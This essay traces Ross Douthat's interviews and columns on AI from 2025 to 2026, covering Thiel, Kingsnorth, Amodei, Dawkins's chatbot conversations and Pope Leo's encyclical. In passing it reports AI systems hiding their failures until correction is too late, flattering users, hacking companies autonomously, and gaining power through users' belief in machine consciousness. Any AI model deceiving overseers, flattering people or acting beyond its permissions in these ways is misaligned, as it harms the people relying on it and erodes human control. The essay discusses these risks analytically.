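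The New York Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* gives AI much more time. The subject comes up after 28 minutes and leads to the future of the human race and, from the 44th minute, the Antichrist. Thiel shares Douthat's belief in stagnation and had reviewed his book "The Decadent Society" for the religious journal First Things.

Thiel dates the slowdown to about 1970 and thinks computing is the main exception. He considers stagnation the greater danger because he thinks modern societies depend on growth and would break down without it. He therefore wants people to take much more risk, and gave the example of dementia research, which he said had made no progress in 40 or 50 years.

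Thiel called AI "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps a percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He wasn't sure a similar boost from AI would be enough to end the stagnation. He conceded that AI had dangers but said he would accept it, since there was almost no progress elsewhere.

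Douthat asked about the theory that a superintelligence would also quickly solve problems in the physical world. Thiel doubted that a lack of intelligence was holding progress back. He said Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ, but society already has brilliant people and doesn't know what to do with them. This resembles Douthat's argument to Kokotajlo about zoning and supply chains, and it is a fair reason to expect cures and factories to lag behind advances in AI models. It is less convincing about AI research itself, and the acceleration that METR later estimated at Anthropic fits badly with the comparison to the early internet.

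In the exchange that people remember, Douthat returned to a subject he had raised with Kokotajlo, that many people working on AI hope for a successor species or a merger with machines. He said he assumed Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said the question contained many others. Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

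Thiel's next remarks suggest that he hesitated over the meaning of "endure", though viewers readily took his pause for indifference to human extinction. He is a transhumanist who wants people to escape ageing and death in radically changed bodies, and he complained that existing attempts to alter the body are pathetically small. If "endure" means that humans stay as they are, he opposes it. This is a difficulty for anyone who worries about existential risk, because people who all say they want humanity to survive may disagree about whether thoroughly re-engineered descendants would count as human.

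Thiel, who is a Christian, argued that from an orthodox Christian perspective transhumanism doesn't go far enough, because it changes the body but not the soul. Douthat agreed that religion should be a friend to science. But he said that Christians expect God's grace to perfect both body and soul, and that someone who tries to do this alone with a lot of machines is likely to end up as a character in a dystopia.

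### The Antichrist argument

According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, the research institute that did much to start the field of AI safety, and he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013. In October 2024 he was still telling the Hoover Institution that AI, like nuclear weapons, has apocalyptic potential and that people should take it seriously, but he had come to fear the proposed remedies more than AI itself.

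Thiel told Douthat that people respond to every existential risk with the same proposal, a world government strong enough to prevent it. For nuclear weapons, that means a United Nations with real power, and for AI, an authority that controls the world's computers and logs every keystroke so that nobody can build a dangerous system in secret. A government able to do that could do almost anything else, and nobody would be left outside it to resist. The Antichrist of Christian prophecy rules the whole world, and Thiel thinks the old stories never explained how he takes power, beyond giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel's explanation is that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon constantly and promise to prevent it. Thiel said such a ruler might have been an evil scientist in the 17th century but today would more likely resemble the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

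In Thiel's account, AI safety is itself a threat because people who warn about AI, whether or not they mean to, spread the fear that would let a tyrant rise to power by offering protection from AI. Douthat had told Conversations with Tyler in January that AI doomers were in effect describing an Antichrist, though in their version the tyrant is the machine itself.

The worry about concentrated power is serious, and many AI safety researchers share it. If dangerous systems become cheap to build, preventing people everywhere from building them would require more and more surveillance. But this argument doesn't show whether the risk is real, because a would-be tyrant looking for a pretext would give the same warning as someone who was honestly worried. Not every remedy leads to a world state, either. Governments have used treaties and inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though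 imperfectly, for more than half a century without creating a world ruler.

Douthat's objection was more personal, because Thiel had invested in AI and, through Palantir, in military and surveillance technology. Douthat said that a ruler who wanted to freeze progress and keep order would still need tools, and might be delighted with what Palantir had built so far. He asked whether it would be an irony of history if Thiel hastened the arrival of the Antichrist he was warning about.

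Thiel said that there were many possible scenarios and that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. Douthat said he didn't think so either, but asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel replied that the world had already been submitting for 50 years to "peace and safety", which he reads in the First Letter to the Thessalonians as the Antichrist's slogan. His evidence was that other countries defer to American regulators on drugs and nuclear power. This doesn't answer the objection, because slow drug approvals are very different from tyranny, and a surveillance system remains useful to a tyrant whatever its investors intended. Douthat made the stronger argument, but he softened it immediately.

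Vance treated the danger from AI as real but put it second to the rivalry with China, while Thiel was more afraid of the measures that might be taken against it. Vance doubted that one country could stop alone. The natural solution is an agreement that binds both countries, but Thiel's argument makes people suspicious of such agreements. Someone who accepted both men's arguments would have no acceptable way to stop, however bad the evidence of danger became.

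### Reactions on the right and elsewhere

Few people seem to have noticed what Vance said about AI. The print excerpt that Douthat introduced in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies* was all about immigration and the courts, and Catholic News Agency (2025) concentrated on how Vance reconciled his faith with deportations. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, had responded to an earlier Vance speech on AI in terms close to those Vance used in Rome. It argued that "doomers" are right to fear a worshipful servitude to machines but wrong to think the only alternative is to hate AI, and that the missing answer was church.

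The Thiel interview spread much more widely. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) counted more than 180,000 YouTube views in four days, and many of the jokes cast Thiel as the Antichrist. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* found him thoughtful and articulate, but found it disturbing how a man with so much wealth and influence handled the biggest questions of human existence.

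Some conservatives took the argument seriously. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, quoted the interview in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* and praised Thiel's confidence in bringing the Books of Daniel and Revelation to a secular public. Lonsdale is not a neutral judge, given what Douthat had said about Palantir. First Things ran an essay Thiel co-wrote in its November 2025 issue and had him on its podcast for *Where Is the Antichrist?*. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel also gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026 to some institutional resistance, and later published a second, more pointed essay in First Things.

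Jonah Goldberg, a conservative critic of Trump who spent two decades at National Review, hosted Douthat on his Dispatch podcast on July 10, 2025, in an episode titled *Apocalypse Now*. They talked for 84 minutes about subjects including the Thiel interview, the Antichrist and "performative apocalypticism", meaning talk of the end times that is partly a pose. It is fair to suspect a billionaire on a speaking tour of this, although Thiel had been making versions of the argument for some time before he met Douthat. The podcast also brought the interview to a mostly conservative audience, unlike that of the Times.

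In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse, who is not religious, took Thiel to be saying that the people and forces opposed to technological progress are the Antichrist. This oversimplifies Thiel's argument by leaving out the ruler who exploits their fear, but it is easy to read the remark about Thunberg that way. Woodhouse had recently interviewed one of those opponents, the Orthodox Christian novelist Paul Kingsnorth, at a camp in Wyoming. Douthat would interview Kingsnorth that autumn.

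## From Paul Kingsnorth to the pope's encyclical, autumn 2025 to 2026

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist, was an environmental activist before he became a Christian in 2020. He writes about what he calls the Machine, the combined power of technology, money and the state, which he thinks is uprooting people from nature, tradition and God. Douthat interviewed him in November 2025 for the *Interesting Times* episode "This Is the War Against Human Nature", which takes its title from Kingsnorth's description of technology's advance. Kingsnorth told Douthat that there is "something very spiritually dark about the internet".

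Kingsnorth's explanation is theological. In a passage quoted by Mere Orthodoxy (2023), he wrote that "the rebellion against God manifested itself in a rebellion against creation", and he counts human nature as part of creation. He objects to what AI's makers want it to do, whereas people who fear misaligned machines worry that AI will not do it. Solving alignment would therefore give him little reason for relief, because a machine that reliably gave people ease and distraction would be even harder to refuse. In his novel "Alexandria" (2020), which he and Douthat discussed, the remaining humans of a distant future must decide whether to accept a machine intelligence's invitation to leave their bodies behind.

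Researchers can test whether a model deceives them, but no experiment could settle whether technology is at war with human nature, because the answer depends on what one thinks human beings are for. Still, Kingsnorth's objection applies to outcomes that safety researchers would count as successes, such as the ending of AI 2027 in which the AI systems stay aligned and almost nobody has a job.

Douthat agreed with Kingsnorth only in part. Nine of the episode's 50 minutes went to the case for modernity. That case comes naturally to Douthat, who regards stagnation as a misfortune and had told Thiel that religion should be a friend to science. Anyone who rejects the Machine as a whole has to account for the benefits of medicine, since in most societies before industrialisation about half of all children died before adulthood.

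The two men also talked about Thiel, Elon Musk and the Antichrist. Thiel expects the Antichrist to exploit fear of technology, while Kingsnorth sees something dark in the technology itself. Christian prophecy is probably not much help in deciding what to do about AI if two Christians can draw such different warnings from it.

### Dario Amodei and the side of the human race

On February 12, 2026, Douthat released an *Interesting Times* interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The episode appears under several titles, including "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?" and "Anthropic's Chief on A.I." Douthat opened by asking whether "the lords of artificial intelligence" are on the side of the human race, and called this his core question for Amodei.

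Douthat let Amodei make the optimistic case first. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), Amodei said he had been a biologist and had come to feel that biology was too complicated for humans. He wanted AI to do the biologist's whole job, including proposing experiments and inventing techniques. His example was the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which he said came about because someone working on gene therapy happened to attend a lecture on bacterial immune systems. He thought someone could have made that connection 30 years earlier.

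Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses", perhaps 100 million AI systems that each match the best humans and work on different problems. His hopes don't depend on a godlike superintelligence. He thinks intelligence has diminishing returns, because researchers still have to run experiments and get medicines past regulators. Douthat had made a similar argument to Kokotajlo about zoning and factories, and Thiel had made one about IQ. Amodei accepted these limits but still expected AI to be the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity. The limits also offer little reassurance about loss of control, since 100 million geniuses with the wrong goals would be very dangerous even if none of them were godlike.

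He also thought AI might raise economic growth in rich countries to 10 or 15 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold annually, and he suspected the wider industry's was growing at a similar rate. He said that after a few more years at that rate, the industry would be adding a trillion dollars of revenue a year, a few percent of American GDP. He admitted that there is "no science of calculating these numbers". Revenue is also a poor measure of growth, because customers would otherwise have spent some of that money on other things. If he is even half right, though, the stagnation Douthat described in "The Decadent Society" is over, and the hard political problem becomes how to share the wealth.

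### Office jobs

Douthat reminded Amodei of his warning that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and asked which professions were most exposed. Amodei said that six months earlier he would have named data entry, legal document review and the work of first-year financial analysts. He now thought disruption might come faster in software engineering, because programmers are used to rapid change and adopt new tools quickly, whereas banks and manufacturers take longer. He didn't think the models were inherently better at code. He thought the country of geniuses might arrive in one or two years, or perhaps five, with the economic effects following more slowly.

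Douthat and Amodei discussed the "centaur" phase, in which a person and an AI work together. Amodei said that for 15 or 20 years after Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a human checking a chess computer's moves could beat any human or computer playing alone, but that eventually the human stopped adding anything. He said software engineering was already in its centaur phase and demand for engineers might even rise for a while, but he feared the phase would be very short. People had moved from farms to factories to offices over decades or centuries, he said, and this change might take only a few years.

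Douthat answered that hospitals had kept hiring radiologists even though AI had for a while been better than them at reading some scans, so perhaps people in many fields would simply prefer to stay in the centaur phase. This is a better argument than the one he made to Kokotajlo about human plumbers, because it relies on something that has already happened. But radiologists do more than read scans, so their continued employment is weaker evidence about jobs that consist mostly of producing documents. Chess is an imperfect guide too, since chess programs don't have to deal with frightened patients or lawsuits.

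### Authoritarian governments and rogue AI

Amodei believed that AI inherently favours economic growth and curing disease, but he worried that it might not favour liberty. He wanted the United States and other democracies to stay ahead in AI so that they could win the information war and protect countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan. But he said democracies had to be careful about how they built swarms of AI-powered drones. Someone would have to control the swarms, and "that oversight doesn't exist today". He also thought Americans would need to rethink their constitutional rights, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, because AI can make surveillance much more powerful.

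His strategy therefore requires democracies to acquire the same tools he fears in the hands of dictators, and to do so before they can control those tools. He doubted that treaties could fully restrain the competition, because the advantage at stake is so large, though he thought an agreement on biological weapons was more feasible. Vance had given Douthat a cruder version of this argument in Rome. Both versions have the same weakness, since a lead over China doesn't help the makers of an American system control it.

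In a May 2026 interview, Kyle Chan argued that the United States and China are not really in one race, which casts doubt on another part of Amodei's strategy. If Chan is right, the democracies may be hurrying to beat a rival that is mostly pursuing a different goal, and they could spend more time on safety.

Amodei considers the risk of AI going rogue a complex engineering problem. His position falls between that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who thinks AI systems will simply follow human instructions, and that of some people who fear AI and think nobody can solve the problem. Amodei's view is reasonable for present systems, whose failures researchers can observe and correct. But engineers usually learn by letting things fail, and the scenario Kokotajlo had described to Douthat is frightening because a capable enough system would hide its failures until it was too late to correct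 them.

Anthropic's main tool for shaping Claude's behaviour is a document it calls a constitution, which it uses in training. The company published a new version in January 2026. Amodei favoured teaching a model principles over giving it rigid rules. Principles should work better in situations nobody foresaw, but they also give a model more room to reason its way to a bad conclusion.

### Machine consciousness

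Kokotajlo had told Douthat that philosophers disagree about whether future AI systems will have real experience. Amodei was similarly uncertain about existing ones: "We don't know if the models are conscious." He wasn't sure what it would mean for a model to be conscious, but he was open to the idea. Possible signs included patterns of activity inside the models that seem to correspond to anxiety, and statements of discomfort in their output. These are weak evidence of experience, since a model trained on human writing has to represent anxiety somehow to write about it.

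The conversation also covered a practical danger that exists whether or not the models feel anything. If users believe that an AI is conscious, they may become less willing to keep it under human control. A machine could then gain power without seizing it, because people would feel they had no right to withhold it.

The interview ended with the poem that gave Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" its title. In it, Richard Brautigan imagines people freed from work and returned to nature while machines watch over them. Readers disagree about whether he meant it as a dream or a satire. Amodei said he wondered whether the distance between the good ending and some subtle bad endings was "relatively small", and compared it to eating a particular fruit in a garden, a reference to the story of the Fall.

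Amodei gave Douthat little reason to doubt that he wants humanity to flourish and stay in charge. That only partly answers the opening question, because even a chief executive on humanity's side still faces competition. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for AI companies to slow down, arguing that the technology was advancing faster than its safeguards.

### The atheist and the chatbot

Douthat returned to the subject of consciousness in *The atheist and the machine god*, a column of May 9, 2026. The biologist Richard Dawkins, Britain's best-known atheist, had published an essay about his conversations with Claude, which he nicknamed "Claudia". Douthat shared the general amusement at how easily the chatbot had flattered Dawkins, but thought the essay raised a real difficulty for materialists.

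He set it out as a dilemma. If Claude is conscious, then engineers have built a mind without knowing how consciousness works, which he called science with "extremely spooky characteristics". If Claude is capable but not conscious, then intelligence doesn't need consciousness, and it is hard to explain why evolution produced consciousness at all. Dawkins suggested that consciousness might be a mere ornament. Douthat replied that an ornament would be very unlikely to match reality so closely that people's sense of willing and reasoning lines up with what they actually do and argue. He thinks this match is more probable in a universe where mind comes before matter.

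The first half of the dilemma is not very troubling, because people brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about yeast. A materialist can answer the second half that evolution found one way of producing intelligence and engineers found another, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping. The argument from the match between mind and behaviour is harder to dismiss, and philosophers take it seriously. But a materialist who thinks mental states simply are brain states will see no coincidence to explain.

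The column's remarks on Dawkins's vulnerability are more relevant to AI risk. Douthat wrote that if a professional sceptic could fall for Claudia, many other people would treat a stronger AI as an oracle and feel "supernatural awe". A year earlier, he had used his Coca-Cola example to question whether a superintelligence could gain power through persuasion. His later argument weakens that earlier one, because an oracle that millions of people consult in private is a much more plausible route to influence than an advertising campaign.

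### The encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed "Magnifica Humanitas", his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of "Rerum novarum", Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial age.

*The Pope and AI*, a collection of summaries its compiler produced with Google's Gemini, reports that Leo denies AI can think, feel joy or pain, or have a moral conscience, and that he treats it as a tool. Dappled Things' *Making All Things New* quotes him as writing that technology is not in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity". He warns about unemployment, the concentration of power in a few companies and the use of autonomous weapons, and he rejects transhumanism. His remedies include regulation, transparency and international governance.

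Douthat called his column on the letter "Pope Leo Isn't Standing Athwart the Singularity", after William F. Buckley's line that a conservative magazine should stand athwart history, yelling Stop. He argued that Leo treats AI largely as an ordinary technology, as important as the internet, that society can manage with established Catholic social teaching. Unlike the steam engine, AI makes people ask what a mind is. Douthat contrasted Leo's calm with remarks at the Vatican launch by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, who described internal states in AI models that resemble fear and joy. Douthat thought that a machine that speaks to each user personally creates a temptation to idolatry, even if it is never conscious.

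He is right that AI raises questions that earlier machines did not. For existential risk, however, the more important difference between an AI agent and a steam engine is that the agent can pursue a goal by means nobody chose for it. Leo could be right that AI has no inner life and still be wrong to treat it as an ordinary tool.

Douthat also complained that Leo's practical proposals, like those of many popes before him, assume a well-meaning, social-democratic world authority that doesn't exist. Brown (2026), in *Pope's prescriptions for world that doesn't exist*, made the same complaint in the Anglican Church Times, admitting to an urge to scribble "You and whose army?" on Vatican documents. Some conservative Catholics have been saying this for decades. They trace the Vatican's faith in liberal institutions to John XXIII in the early 1960s and point to its steady support for a United Nations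 that has failed to settle international conflicts. The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, was also suspicious of transnational management. The critics are right that no such authority exists, but they still face the same problem as Leo, which is that AI developed in one country can harm people in all of them.

Vance praised the pope's intervention. This was consistent with what he had told Douthat in Rome, that he was praying for the Church to give moral leadership on AI. But his praise did not commit him to the international regulation that Leo asked for.

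Other critics thought Leo had been too mild. *Idols of the Valley*, by the conservative political scientist Yuval Levin in The New Atlantis, calls the letter "wise but frustrating". Greg Conti of Princeton went further in Compact with *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI*. He accused Leo of accepting technological development as "the natural course of human events" at a time when most Americans were alarmed by AI, and wanted the pope to call for resistance.

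### Too late and too early

In June, Douthat answered Conti in *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?* He agreed that Leo could have gone deeper into "the sheer strangeness" of AI, but he thought a papal call for mass resistance would have come too late, because AI had already created so much wealth and drawn in so many institutions that nobody could simply suppress it. He thought it would also have come too early, because people turn against a technology only when its harms are undeniable. He pointed out that governments regulated industry after its abuses appeared, and that the movement to limit nuclear weapons had Hiroshima and Nagasaki as its object lesson.

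Douthat had told Kokotajlo much the same in 2025. Now he added a religious reason for patience, that Christians can trust God to give humanity enough time to tame whatever goes wrong, unless this is "the last technological temptation of all". That exception is exactly what people who fear extinction worry about. Kokotajlo's 2025 answer, that nobody could learn from an AI takeover afterwards, also applies to Douthat's historical examples.

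Douthat advised anyone convinced of AI's existential dangers to support incremental regulation and greater political awareness, even if they want a complete moratorium. He thought critics who fear its effects on culture should condemn particular uses, saying that students who cheat with AI are doing something gravely wrong, that a novelist who gives a chapter to AI has committed a career-ending offence, and that treating a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend is a sin. This is closer to Kingsnorth's concerns than to Kokotajlo's, but Douthat wants people to set limits on how they use AI and does not expect them to escape the AI age.

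### "60 Minutes"

News of Douthat's move to "60 Minutes" came on July 28, 2026. Bari Weiss, the head of CBS News and a former Times opinion writer, had hired him. In *Ross Douthat and the case for the Catholic lay intellectual*, written for the Jesuit magazine America, McCormick (2026) argued that Douthat's greatest contribution had been to show that Catholicism is still an intellectually serious way of understanding the world. Before leaving the Times, Douthat recorded a farewell conversation with fellow columnist Ezra Klein.

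Douthat closed his first appearance on the new programme, on September 13, with a short segment on AI, saying that "no story looms larger". *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut* (Gilmour, 2026) quotes the segment in full. He gave three examples from recent news. An AI system had solved in 88 hours a mathematics problem that people had struggled with for almost a century, other systems had hacked into companies on their own, and a researcher had quit a major AI firm with a warning that uncontrolled AI could wipe out the human race. The researcher was Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic. Douthat told viewers they didn't have to believe that prophecy, but that there might be "a narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe.

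This warning was far more urgent than anything in his June column and is hard to reconcile with it. If people act only after a disaster, and they need to act this year, then either the disaster must come very soon or people must for once act without one. The hacking incidents may have seemed to him like the visible harm he had been waiting for. They are good evidence that companies don't fully control their systems, and the mathematics is good evidence of how fast those systems are improving. Neither shows that it will be too late to act in a year, and he didn't explain why he chose that deadline. AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot in first episode* (2026) introduced the warning as "a couple of fun facts about AI".

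President Trump said the same day that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. Douthat interviewed him eight weeks later, after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. CBS News broadcast the interview on November 8, and its *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) lists AI among the subjects. DePaolo (2026), in *Ross Douthat Praised for '60 Minutes' Trump Interview*, collected praise from journalists on the left and right. Several of them focused on Trump's refusal to forgive his enemies, and none mentioned AI.
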